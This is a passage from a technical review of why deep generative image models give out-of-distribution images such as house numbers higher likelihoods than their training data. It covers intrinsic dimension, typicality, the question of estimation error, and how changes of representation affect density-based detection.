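Kamkari and colleagues resolve this puzzle by distinguishing density from probability. A region can have a very high density and still almost never produce a sample, provided it is thin enough. They illustrate this with a model that mixes two normal distributions in three dimensions, far apart from each other:

- The in-distribution component has weight 1 − δ and standard deviations σ, σ and ε along the three axes. With ε much smaller than σ, it is shaped like a sheet.
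- The foreign component has weight δ and standard deviations ε, σ and ε, which makes it a thread.

The density of a normal distribution at its centre is inversely proportional to the product of its standard deviations. The ratio of the two densities, each at the centre of its own component, is therefore

$$\frac{p(\text{thread})}{p(\text{sheet})}=\frac{\delta/(\sigma\varepsilon^2)}{(1-\delta)/(\sigma^2\varepsilon)}=\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

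For small δ, the thread has the higher density whenever ε is less than σδ. With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the density is about 634 at the centre of the sheet and about 6,349 at the centre of the thread. Only one sample in a thousand comes from the thread, even though its central density is ten times higher, because its volume is 10,000 times smaller.

In this example the thread has one fewer wide direction than the sheet. If it had k fewer, the ratio would be about δ(σ/ε)^k. With k = 10 and σ only ten times ε, the density on the thread would be ten times higher than on the sheet even if only one sample in a billion came from the thread. Images have thousands of dimensions, so k could easily be much larger.

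Kamkari and colleagues measure thinness by local intrinsic dimension, which counts the independent directions of variation around a single point rather than for a whole dataset. It is 1 on a circle drawn in the plane and 2 on their sheet. If R is small but larger than the thickness ε, the probability within distance R of a point grows roughly like R² around the sheet but only like R around the thread. In the two-pixel example, Q shrinks towards a line as its correlation approaches 1, and its intrinsic dimension drops from 2 to 1. Smoothness therefore lowers the dimension as well as lowering the entropy and making prediction easier.

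This explains why simpler images can get higher likelihoods than the training data, while more complex images don't. A model can give simple out-of-distribution images a high density but almost no total probability, because they occupy very little volume. Images that vary along more dimensions than the training data occupy a large volume, so if the model gave them a high density, it would also generate them.

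### A detector with two thresholds

This explanation suggests a way to detect out-of-distribution images that get high likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues accept an image only if both its log-density and its local intrinsic dimension are high enough. The test still rejects images with a low log-density, but it also rejects those with a high log-density and a low dimension.

They estimate the dimension from the model itself, because estimates from neighbouring samples need samples near the test image, and a model trained on other data doesn't produce any. For a flow, they compute the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to image and count its singular values above a cut-off. Each singular value measures how far the image moves when the noise moves along one of a set of independent directions. For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and record the direction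 in which the network would move each noisy copy to clean it. These directions should point straight back towards the surface on which the data lie. They estimate the dimension of that surface by subtracting the number of independent directions from the number of pixels times channels. They set the cut-offs by comparison with a standard estimate on the training data, so they need no out-of-distribution images.

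The table compares the single threshold with the two thresholds, for a spline flow and a diffusion model.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
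| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.796 | 0.855 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The dimension estimates also differ as predicted. Under a flow trained on FashionMNIST, the digits have higher likelihoods and lower estimated dimensions than the clothing. Plotting likelihood against dimension clearly separates the two datasets, although neither measure does so alone.

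The AUCs for two thresholds are somewhat inflated. A single threshold gives one power for each false positive rate, but many pairs of thresholds give the same rate with different powers. Kamkari and colleagues use the pair with the highest power at each rate, and finding it requires the foreign images. Because a pair can switch the dimension threshold off, the result can never be worse than that of the likelihood alone. Choosing pairs this way cannot account for a rise from 0.063 to 0.936, but it makes the small improvements hard to interpret, and a user who had to fix both thresholds in advance would probably get worse results.

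For flows, the two measurements also partly overlap because they use the same singular values. The dimension estimate counts these values, and the volume term of the log-density is minus the sum of their logarithms, so small singular values both raise the density and lower the estimated dimension. The flow results therefore confirm that house numbers score highly because the model squeezes them into a small volume, as the volume term had already suggested in 2018, but they are weaker evidence about the geometry of the images themselves. The diffusion models provide a more independent check because their dimension estimate comes from a different calculation. Even there, Kamkari and colleagues warn that the estimator gives very different values from established ones on images, and that the detector probably works because it needs only the ranking.

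A model can give a high density to images that it never generates if they lie in a thin region, but this doesn't explain why the thin regions contain house numbers when they could be anywhere in pixel space. Kamkari and colleagues admit that this might look like an "unbelievable coincidence", and they use the work of Kirichenko and colleagues to explain it. A flow that has learned to predict pixels from their neighbours gives a high density to every smooth image, including images of house numbers. Because these images lie in a low-dimensional region, the mistake involves so little probability that training does not correct it.

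Even the combined explanation works poorly for faces. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the two-threshold detector reaches an AUC of only about 0.65 with either model, so the estimated dimension evidently separates these datasets poorly. The likelihood test's AUC on this pair ranges from 0.36 to 0.63 across experiments, and on FashionMNIST against Omniglot it depends even more on the model. The images' entropy and dimension hardly change between experiments, so simplicity alone cannot determine whether an inversion occurs.

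The explanations also differ on whether a perfect model would have the problem. In the two-pixel example it would, because Q lies in the denser part of P's support. Kamkari and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, instead assume that the two kinds of photograph do not overlap, which would mean that the thin region of high density exists only in the model.

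## Is the high likelihood true of the data or an error of the model?

If the true distribution behind CIFAR-10 never produces house numbers, its density there is zero, and every model that gives house numbers a high density is wrong. Alternatively, house numbers may lie where the true density is high, but in a region so small that a sample almost never lands in it. If the models are wrong, better ones should make the threshold test work, but if the high density is real, the test would fail even with a perfect model, and a detector would need a different test statistic.

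### The typical set

The argument that the high density could be real starts from the standard normal distribution in many dimensions. Take 3,072 independent coordinates, as many as a CIFAR-10 image has. The log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{3072}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac12|x|^2 ,$$

which is highest at the centre. The squared length of a sample averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78, so samples lie near radius 55. Their log-density is about 1,536 lower than the log-density at the centre, give or take 39. The density at the centre is therefore about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical sample.

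Samples still almost never land near the centre, because there is so little volume there. A ball of half the typical radius has 2³⁰⁷² (about 10⁹²⁵) times less volume than a ball of the full radius. The density is higher inside the small ball, but not by enough to offset this, so the chance that a sample lands in it is below 10⁻⁴²⁴.

Information theory has a name for the region where samples do land. In their 2019 paper on typicality, Nalisnick and colleagues use the textbook definition, which applies to sequences of N independent draws. A sequence belongs to the typical set if

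$$H(P)-\varepsilon \;\le\; -\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n)\;\le\; H(P)+\varepsilon ,$$

where H(P) is the entropy and ε a small tolerance. The middle term converges to the entropy as N grows, so for large N the typical set holds nearly all the probability.

A single image is a sequence of length one, and the theorem promises nothing about those. But when the coordinates are independent, log p(x) is a sum over coordinates, and the coordinates can play the part of the sequence. For the standard normal distribution in d dimensions, the condition becomes

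$$\tfrac12\,\big|\,|x|^2-d\,\big|\le\varepsilon ,$$

which describes a thin shell of radius √d. *SCOPED* (2025), which applies typicality to diffusion models, uses the same shell as its example.

Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured that image models behave the same way. Their FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, yet it never generated one. They proposed judging an input by whether it lies in the model's typical set.

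Their argument was about the model's typical set, and they did not discuss whether the model was right about the data. Zhang and colleagues point out that later authors read it as a claim about the data distribution itself. They call this stronger claim the typical set hypothesis: the out-distributions people care about can lie in regions where the true density is high but the total probability is small.

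The normal distribution shows that such regions can exist, but it poorly matches the likelihoods measured on images. For any normal distribution in d dimensions, the maximum log-density, at the centre, exceeds the average by exactly d/2 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension. Under the Glow model that Nalisnick's group trained on CIFAR-10 in 2018, images of house numbers scored 1.075 bits per dimension higher than the CIFAR-10 test images, and a mid-grey image scored 2.875 higher. Both gaps are larger than any input could produce under a normal distribution fitted to the images.

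### How well does the typicality test work?

The batch test compares a batch's average log-density with the training average. Its results on clothing and letters depended heavily on the model, but it did better on colour photographs. The table shows the share of batches of M images that Nalisnick and colleagues flagged using Glow. The test flagged at most 2% of in-distribution batches.

| Trained on | Foreign images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
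|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |

They also tried a version that measures only how far the length of the flow's noise vector is from √d. If house numbers were near the centre of the flow's normal distribution, like the black image in the analogy, this version should have flagged them. With the CIFAR-10 model it flagged only 9%, 19% and 35% of house-number batches at the three batch sizes, and with the FashionMNIST model it flagged no batches of digits at all. In an ordinary Glow, the high density of these images comes mostly from the volume term, so the picture of a shell around an empty centre does not describe what the flow does with them.

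Nalisnick and colleagues argue that the test is consistent except against a Q whose typical set is a subset of the model's. They regard this limitation as reasonable, and add that a model with higher entropy has a larger typical set, which makes it easier for Q's typical set to fit inside. The exception is wider, because the test misses any Q whose samples have the same average log-density under the model as the model's own samples. For example, if the model is P = N(0,1) and Q = N(0.8, 0.6²), the average of x² under Q is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, the same as under P. The average log-densities therefore agree, and the test cannot detect Q at any batch size. Yet Q's typical set is not a subset of P's, since a batch in which every input equals 1.4 is typical for Q but not for P.

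They also use the subset condition to explain why the test fails on CIFAR-100, claiming that CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100. Even if it were, that would not satisfy the condition, which requires the out-distribution, here CIFAR-100, to be a subset of CIFAR-10.

### One image at a time

In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020), Wang, Dai and colleagues tried the test on single images, using autoregressive models and a multivariate normal distribution fitted to the pixels. They measured how far each image's log-density was from the in-distribution median. *The Signal in the Noise* contains a similar comparison for flow matching, a recent way to train continuous flows, but uses distance from the average. Each cell gives the AUC of the plain threshold, then the AUC of the distance.

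| Trained on | Foreign images | Autoregressive | Normal distribution | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.02 / 0.76 | 0.105 / 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.77 / 0.69 | 0.496 / 0.421 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 / 0.78 | 0.03 / 0.80 | 0.179 / 0.656 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 / 0.84 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.728 / 0.688 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 / 0.93 | 0.00 / 0.81 | not tested |
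| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 / 0.55 | 0.11 / 0.64 | not tested |

Scoring by distance from the middle gives moderately good detection in the cases with the worst inversions, but usually makes detection somewhat worse where the threshold already worked. It helps little when the log-densities overlap. Wang and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10 against the part of CIFAR-100 that has no related classes, and got AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.59.

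Under the flow-matching model, the typicality test does worse than chance at telling faces from CIFAR-10 images because the faces' log-densities cluster more tightly around the CIFAR-10 average than the CIFAR-10 images' own log-densities do. The typicality argument relies on in-distribution inputs concentrating near their average log-density. Wang and colleagues note that the theorems they know of cover distributions whose log-density curves downwards everywhere, or long sequences whose statistics stay the same throughout. Photographs may not fit either description.

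Without this concentration, the typicality test can fail badly. Suppose P is an equal mixture of two normal distributions in 3,072 dimensions, both centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 in every coordinate. Samples from the narrow component have log-densities about 2,130 higher than samples from the wide one. The average log-density is about 1,065 from either group, and P produces almost no samples near it. Let Q be a normal distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 1.3 in every coordinate. Its samples have log-densities very close to P's average, so the typicality test ranks nearly every sample from Q as more typical than every sample from P. The test's AUC is almost 0, while a plain likelihood threshold gets 0.5.

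CIFAR-10 seems to have a milder form of this problem. *The Signal in the Noise* used a model trained on CIFAR-10 to score a pool of CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, and the images with the highest and lowest likelihoods both came from CIFAR-10. Those with the highest likelihoods showed objects on a constant background, and the typicality test wrongly flagged them as the most out-of-distribution images in the pool.

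The same model also scored damaged versions of CIFAR-10 images. Averaged over 19 kinds of damage, the AUC was 0.59 for the plain threshold and 0.69 for typicality. For reduced contrast, which raises the likelihood, typicality improved the AUC from 0.19 to 0.69. For JPEG compression, both tests were slightly worse than guessing, at 0.45 and 0.44.

Zhang and colleagues observe that if a model wrongly gives some foreign images much higher likelihoods than the training images, those likelihoods will be far from the training average, and the distance test will catch the images. The test would catch them for the same reason if the high likelihoods were correct, so its success against images of house numbers is not evidence that their high density is real. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that methods inspired by typicality may succeed because they correct errors of the model.

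### Must the supports overlap?

House numbers can have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution only if they lie inside its support. By Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues, when the out-distribution Q sometimes produces inputs inside the support of the in-distribution P, every test has a positive probability of error. A test that accepts an input both distributions can produce will sometimes miss a foreign input, and a test that flags it will sometimes raise a false alarm. So if house numbers lay inside the support of CIFAR-10, no detector could separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN perfectly, which Zhang and colleagues find implausible.

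The proposition needs a small correction. The paper's own distribution R, made by moving every sample of a two-dimensional normal distribution onto the diagonal, lies inside the support of P, yet a test that flags the diagonal makes no errors. Perfect detection is impossible only if some region has positive probability under both distributions.

More importantly, the unavoidable error may be far too small to notice. For any test, the false positive rate and the share of missed OOD inputs add up to at least

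$$\int \min\big(p(x),q(x)\big)\,dx ,$$

and this can be tiny even when the supports coincide. The earlier pair of normal distributions in 3,072 dimensions, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.9, both have the whole space as their support, yet the best test has an AUC within one hundred-millionth of 1. So the ease with which people tell a frog from a house number does not rule out overlapping supports.

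### A wrong model can beat the true one

Overlap has another consequence that Zhang and colleagues count against the hypothesis: a model that gets P wrong can detect Q better than P itself. Suppose Q gives positive density everywhere, and define a model by

$$p_\theta(x)=\frac1C\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},\qquad C=\int\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx ,$$

provided the integral is finite. A threshold on this model's density is a threshold on the likelihood ratio, which no test can beat. Unless p already ranks inputs in the same order, the wrong model has the higher AUC.

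*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example in which in-distribution inputs come from N(0,1), OOD inputs come from N(2,1), and the model is N(μ,1) with μ free. The true model, μ = 0, has an AUC of 0.855. Moving μ to −1 makes the model fit the data worse but raises the AUC to 0.919. As μ goes to minus infinity, the AUC approaches 0.921, the highest any test can achieve, while the model's divergence from the true distribution becomes infinite. A model centred far to the left ranks inputs by how far right they lie, which is the best ranking for detecting this particular OOD distribution.

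To show the effect with deep models, Zhang and colleagues needed an in-distribution whose density they knew exactly. They took a Glow that others had trained on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution P. They then drew 40,000 samples from it and trained a smaller Glow on them for only 50 epochs, so that it would be noticeably wrong. On new samples from P, the smaller Glow scored 3.67 bits per dimension, against 3.45 for the true model. With CelebA as the out-distribution, detection had an AUC of 0.96 using the true density and 0.98 using the smaller Glow. The smaller Glow gave lower likelihoods than the true model to both kinds of image, but the drop was larger for the CelebA faces.

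This gain is small and comes from one model and one pair of datasets, but the theorem behind it does not depend on the experiment. The theorem has an awkward consequence for anyone who hopes that better density models will bring better detectors, though the consequence can still be true. The theorem does not show that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports. If they do, the true density gives perfect detection, and no wrong model can do better.

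*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds evidence that a better fit does not always bring better detection. In one experiment, a classifier's features for ImageNet photographs were modelled with one normal component per class. As the estimated covariance was gradually replaced with the identity matrix, the model fitted the data less well but detected foreign images better. In another, RealNVP flows of several sizes were trained on CelebA, and those with higher likelihoods on faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. These results are consistent with either position, because a model can improve on the training distribution without improving on foreign images.

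### Is the typical set the right set?

Even if the supports overlap, the choice of the typical set as the region to accept needs a justification. The usual one is that the typical set is small and holds nearly all the probability. Zhang and colleagues reply that the same is true of many other sets.

Their example is a long series of flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. With 100 flips, the sequences with 65 to 85 heads make up less than 0.2% of all sequences but hold about 98% of the probability. These sequences form a typical set. The most probable single sequence, 100 heads, is outside this set. Its probability is about 3.2 × 10⁻¹³, compared with about 3.8 × 10⁻²⁵ for any particular sequence with 75 heads.

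If we replace one sequence in the typical set, 75 heads followed by 25 tails, with the sequence of 100 heads, the new set is the same size and has a slightly higher probability. It is better by the criterion of size and probability, yet it accepts 100 heads and rejects a sequence with an ordinary number of heads in a particular order. We could have replaced any other sequence with 75 heads instead. The typical set is distinctive because its members are nearly equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why that property should matter for detection.

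The smallest set with a given probability contains the most probable sequences, which here are all those with at least about 66 heads. The ordinary threshold test accepts exactly these sequences. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the typical set is not the smallest set of high probability, though its size is of the same order.

The practical case for the typical set still depends on an assumption about Q. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time produces about 95 heads in 100 flips. The typical set excludes nearly all of its sequences, while the smallest set accepts them. The typical set is therefore the better choice for someone who expects such coins, but someone who expects only coins with fewer heads loses nothing by using the smallest set. Swapping single sequences makes no practical difference to either choice.

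### A nearly perfect model can still fail

The estimation-error view has to explain how models that generate good images can be so wrong about house numbers, and why they never generate any. Zhang and colleagues answer with a finite example. Let P be uniform over 10⁶ elements, so that each has probability 10⁻⁶. Let Q live on 10⁴ other elements, which P can never produce. The model moves 1% of the probability from P's elements to Q's and spreads it evenly:

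- Each element of P now has probability 0.99 × 10⁻⁶.
- Each element of Q has probability 0.01/10⁴ = 10⁻⁶.

Every foreign element is now about 1% more probable than every in-distribution one, so the threshold test has an AUC of 0. But 99 out of 100 samples from the model are still in-distribution, and the average log-likelihood on data from P falls only from −13.8155 to −13.8255. (The paper labels these numbers negative log-likelihoods, but they are log-likelihoods.) With 10³ foreign elements, moving 0.1% of the probability to them also gives an AUC of 0, and the average falls only to −13.8165.

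In general, if the supports have sizes |P| and |Q|, the order reverses once the model moves more than

$$\frac{|Q|}{|P|+|Q|}$$

of the probability. The smaller the foreign support, the less there is for training to notice. This is close to Kamkari and colleagues' picture of a thin region, except that here the region lies outside the true support, so the density in it is an error.

The mechanism works only if foreign images are much less varied than the training images. Zhang and colleagues consider this plausible, because far more pixel combinations produce textured images than smooth ones. At the extreme, with 256 values per channel, only about 17 million of the 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ possible images of CIFAR-10's size are a single solid colour.

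Glow gives an average house-number image about 2³³⁰⁰ times the probability of an average CIFAR-10 image. In the uniform example, a model that is nearly perfect on its training data can reproduce that ratio only if the support of P is at least 2³³⁰⁰ times as large as that of Q, which is an entropy difference of at least 1.075 bits per dimension. The likelihoods Glow achieves when trained on each dataset are consistent with such a difference but don't establish it. If the true difference is smaller, the model must also fit CIFAR-10 itself noticeably badly.

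Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training objective contributes to the model's error. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(P‖P_θ), which becomes infinite if the model gives zero density to inputs that P produces, but barely changes if the model places a little probability where P has none. Models trained this way therefore tend to spread their probability too widely. The network's design may also matter. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Schirrmeister and colleagues, who replaced the convolutional layers in a Glow with fully connected ones. Detection improved on the problematic pairs, even though the likelihoods got worse.

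A result from Nalisnick and colleagues' work on the typicality test also indicates that their models were inaccurate. If a model matches P, its own samples should have the same average log-density as the training images, so the test could use either average. In practice, the average over the model's samples worked much less well. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged all batches of 25 NotMNIST letters when it used the training average, and none when it used the average over the model's samples. However, a model can be inaccurate in this way and still correctly assign a high density to house numbers.

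### Training the error away

Zhang and colleagues tried to show that existing architectures can represent a density that does not assign high likelihood to out-of-distribution data. They trained PixelCNN++ on FashionMNIST with an objective that raises the likelihood of clothing and lowers that of MNIST digits, and compared this with ordinary maximum likelihood training, using five random seeds for each.

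| Training objective | Log-likelihood of held-out clothing | AUC against MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1550 ± 6 | 0.097 ± 0.004 |
| Raise clothing, lower digits | −1562 ± 7 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |

The log-likelihood falls by 12 nats per image, or about 0.02 bits per dimension, which is less than twice the variation between seeds. The AUC rises from near 0 to 1. So PixelCNN++ can fit the clothing images about equally well whether it ranks digits above or below them. A good held-out likelihood is therefore almost no evidence of which ranking a model has learned, and ordinary training reliably produces the one that puts digits higher.

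The experiment does not show that the second model is closer to the truth. The model learned to give digits a low likelihood because it was trained to, and the test used digits again. The same objective could presumably have lowered the likelihood of some rare kind of clothing, whatever that clothing's true density. The result also does not show that the model would give other foreign images a low likelihood. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows against one out-distribution in a similar way, the flows did not learn to reject another.

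### Replies to the estimation-error view

Wang and colleagues made the main case against blaming deep models. In their experiments, a multivariate normal distribution fails in the same way as the autoregressive models, with an AUC of 0.02 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Its failure cannot come from coupling layers or any other feature of deep networks. They suggest that both failures may occur because probability behaves counter-intuitively in high dimensions. They also found that a white-noise test built from the same models detects many of the out-of-distribution images, and took this as a sign that the models were not badly calibrated.

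But the normal distribution is weak evidence about the true density. It captures only the mean and covariance of the pixels, and samples from it don't look like photographs. Defenders of the estimation-error view can say that the normal distribution fails because it is a bad model of CIFAR-10, and that deep models make the same kind of mistake to a lesser degree. The result does show that the difference in variance and smoothness between the two datasets is enough to produce the inversion.

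Energy-based models provide the best evidence that at least some models' likelihoods are wrong. Such a model learns a score whose exponential is proportional to the density, without computing the constant that scales the exponential to integrate to 1. Two groups reported in 2019 that large energy-based models can give the out-of-distribution images commonly used in tests lower likelihoods than the training images. Other models trained on the same photographs give those images higher likelihoods than the training images, and the two orderings can't both be correct.

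To find out which kind of model to believe, Wang and colleagues built a case in which they knew the answer. They trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true distribution, which gave them a lower bound on the true log-density of any image. They drew 80,000 samples from it and trained a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model on those. For outliers, they set half of the 64 numbers in the autoencoder's code to zero and decoded the result. This moves the code towards the centre of its normal distribution, so they expected the outliers to have a higher density than ordinary samples. The autoencoder's density estimates were indeed higher for the outliers.

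Both trained models also tended to give the outliers higher likelihoods than the ordinary samples. But the energy-based model's scores for the two groups overlapped much more than the true ones did, so it understated a real difference. When an energy-based model gives house numbers a low likelihood, then, the true density there need not be low. Wang and colleagues attribute this error to the model's inductive biases, which they think shape the density far from the data more strongly than the limited training data can. They suspect that autoencoders and autoregressive models make similar mistakes, but they could not run the experiment in reverse because nobody has a reliable way to sample from an energy-based model.

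Their experiment proves that outliers can truly have a higher density than the training data, and that a model which ranks them lower would then be wrong. It doesn't establish whether house numbers are such outliers, because they chose images that the true distribution could in principle produce, and whether CIFAR-10 could produce a house number is the point in dispute. Kim and Yoon credit earlier work with the general argument that an inversion can occur under a perfectly estimated density. Two bell curves are enough to prove that this is possible, but they don't show whether it happens with photographs.

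Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test their assumption of disjoint supports. We would expect a finite collection to contain no house numbers whether their probability were zero or one in a billion. Damaged images are a harder case for their view, because the threshold test fails on them too, but disjoint supports are much less believable there. A slightly blurred or low-contrast photograph of a frog could easily belong to CIFAR-10.

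The estimation-error view also doesn't need strict disjointness. If cameras add a little random noise, the true distribution might give every image a density above zero, even if it is tiny. The threshold test would still work well with the true density as long as house numbers had a lower density than nearly all CIFAR-10 images. But checking this weaker claim also requires knowing the true density where there are no training images, and models that fit the training images equally well assign different densities there.

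The inversion on house numbers seen with Glow has so far persisted in diffusion models and flow matching, with AUCs of 0.064 and 0.105. This counts against the simplest version of the estimation-error view, in which the problem disappears as models improve. It does not refute the version with 10⁶ and 10⁴ elements, where the error remains in a model that is almost perfect by every ordinary measure. Le Lan and Dinh point out that even a perfect density depends on how one represents the images, which is a more basic difficulty for both sides.

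## Does the answer depend on how the input is represented?

A photograph can be stored as red, green and blue intensities, as brightness and two colour channels, or as the logarithms of any of these. Converting between these formats loses nothing apart from rounding, so anyone who can tell which images are out-of-distribution in one format can do so in all of them. But a nonlinear conversion can change which images have higher density, because density is probability per unit volume and the conversion stretches some parts of the space more than others. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that a change of format can reverse the result of a density test even when the model is perfect.

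Suppose z = f(x), where f is smooth and invertible. The density of z is

$$p_Z(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det \dfrac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x)\right|} ,$$

where the denominator is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which f stretches volume around x. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where f pushes them together.

Let x lie between 0 and 1 with density p(x) = 2x. The table shows what happens to the points 0.1 and 0.9 when we record x² or x⁴ instead of x. The last column gives the inputs that a threshold test flags at a false positive rate of 5%.

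| Recorded value | Density at x = 0.1 | Density at x = 0.9 | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 1.8 | x below 0.224 |
| x² | 1 | 1 | no basis for choosing |
| x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 | x above 0.975 |

If the input is represented as x⁴, the stretching factor is 4x³, so the original density 2x becomes 2x/(4x³) = 1/(2x²), which falls as x rises. This reverses the test's ranking of all inputs. If foreign inputs are uniform in x, its AUC drops from 2/3 to 1/3.

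A linear map stretches every region equally, so it doesn't change how inputs rank by likelihood. Shifting the data or rescaling each column to unit variance is therefore harmless, at least for a perfect model.

### The undetectable distributions change too

The level sets also depend on the coordinates. If we record x in the example above, each level set is a single point, so no out-distribution can match P's log-densities. If we record x² instead, the whole interval is one level set, so every out-distribution on it matches P's log-densities.

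The bell curve shows the same effect less drastically. Let P be N(0,1) and record eˣ instead of x. The log-density becomes

$$\log p(x) - x = \text{constant} - \tfrac12 (x+1)^2 ,$$

so each level set now pairs x with −2 − x, where it used to pair x with −x. The table gives the AUC of the threshold test in both coordinates, with perfect knowledge of P.

| Out-distribution | Recording x | Recording eˣ | Best possible |
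|---|---|---|---|
| N(4, 1) | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| N(−4, 1) | 0.995 | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| absolute value of X | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| N(0, 0.1²) | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.94 |

The distribution of |X|, which no test on the log-density of x can detect, becomes almost as detectable as possible. But the distribution obtained by reflecting every point below −1 across −1 becomes undetectable.

Choosing whether to record a quantity or its logarithm is routine, but it can change which inputs a density model flags as anomalous. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) fitted normalizing flows to simulated collisions at the Large Hadron Collider, using either the masses of the two main jets of particles in each collision or the logarithms of those masses. The 1% of events with the lowest density under each choice overlapped by only about 20%. Errors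 in fitting the flows may explain some of the difference, but the change-of-variables formula also predicts a shift. Taking logarithms multiplies the density by the product of the two masses, which makes events with heavy jets look more normal.

Glow's inversion on SVHN also depends on the coordinates. The noise term of a flow's log-density is itself the log-density of the same image in the flow's noise coordinates. In the 2018 experiments, only the volume term put SVHN above CIFAR-10, so the same model ranks the two datasets correctly in noise coordinates, though by a small margin, and wrongly in pixel coordinates.

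The advantage of smooth images also depends on the representation. In the earlier two-pixel example, the smoother pairs from Q scored 0.62 bits higher on average than pairs from P. If we instead describe each pair by the sum of its pixels and the cube root of their difference, the smoother pairs score 0.49 bits lower on average. For an image of 100 independent pairs, the AUC rises from below 0.001 to about 0.99. This map is continuous and invertible, but it stretches small differences far more than large ones. The new coordinates also have a weakness, because pairs whose pixels always differ by about 0.37 would get unusually high densities for the size of their difference.

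### The invariance principle

Le Lan and Dinh argue that such reversals should not happen in a sound method. They hold that, with unlimited data and model capacity, no continuous invertible change of representation should alter the result of anomaly detection. They compare this to classification, where a label belongs to the photographed object and the pixels are only one way of describing it. If a classifier c is perfect on x, and f is an invertible change of representation, then undoing f and applying c is perfect on f(x). They accept that a good representation still helps when data are limited.

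Density tests violate this principle in the most complete way possible. For any strictly positive density on a convex region, there is an invertible map, the Knothe-Rosenblatt rearrangement, that makes the data uniform on a cube. It works through the coordinates in order:

$$z_d = \Pr(X_d \le x_d \mid X_1=x_1,\dots,X_{d-1}=x_{d-1}) .$$

For p(x) = 2x, the map is z = x². In general, each coordinate z is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the earlier coordinates are, so the density is 1 everywhere in the cube. No density threshold can therefore separate any two points. The typicality test also fails, because every point's log-density equals the average.

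One can also give each point almost any density one likes. Choose a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number. Keep every coordinate except the last, and replace that one with

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt .$$

The map stretches volume by a factor of p(x)/s(x), so the new density is p(x) divided by that factor, which is s(x). For example, if p(x) = 2x and s(x) = 1/(2x²), the map is x⁴. In a colour image with 3,072 values, recoding one value in a way that depends on the others would be enough to impose any such ranking of images by density.

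Le Lan and Dinh prove that in two or more dimensions an invertible map can exchange an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Knowing that a flow maps images to standard normal noise therefore does not determine which images are outliers. To construct such a map, they first make the data uniform, then stretch the space linearly until a ball within it, centred on the midpoint of the two points, contains both. Next they rotate the inside of the ball, by half a turn at the two points' distance from the centre and by steadily less towards the surface. This rotation preserves volume, so the data stay uniform, and undoing the first two steps restores the original distribution.

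Their pixel example needs no deliberate recoding. They draw single colour pixels from three groups. The nearly black pixels fill a cube with sides of length 10, while the dark grey and white pixels each fill a cube with sides of length 1. White makes up about one pixel in a thousand, but the black region has a thousand times the volume, so white and black pixels have equal density, and grey pixels have a tenth of it. (The paper gives the share of white as 1001⁻³, but the densities match only if it is 1/1001.) A density test therefore flags only the grey pixels, although a viewer would probably pick out the white ones.

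### Does the support escape the problem?

If foreign inputs lie outside the support of P, their true density is zero, and it stays zero under any invertible change of coordinates because dividing zero by a stretching factor gives zero. So if CIFAR-10 and SVHN have disjoint supports, as Zhang and colleagues assume, the true density allows perfect detection in any such coordinates. The constructions above do not apply to this case, because Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive wherever an input can occur.

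This reply is correct, but it requires disjoint supports. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the supports are disjoint, because even slight Gaussian noise on the data would make the density positive everywhere. The reply also requires a density that is exactly zero outside P's support. Fitted models rarely have one, so the reply usually doesn't apply to their rankings.

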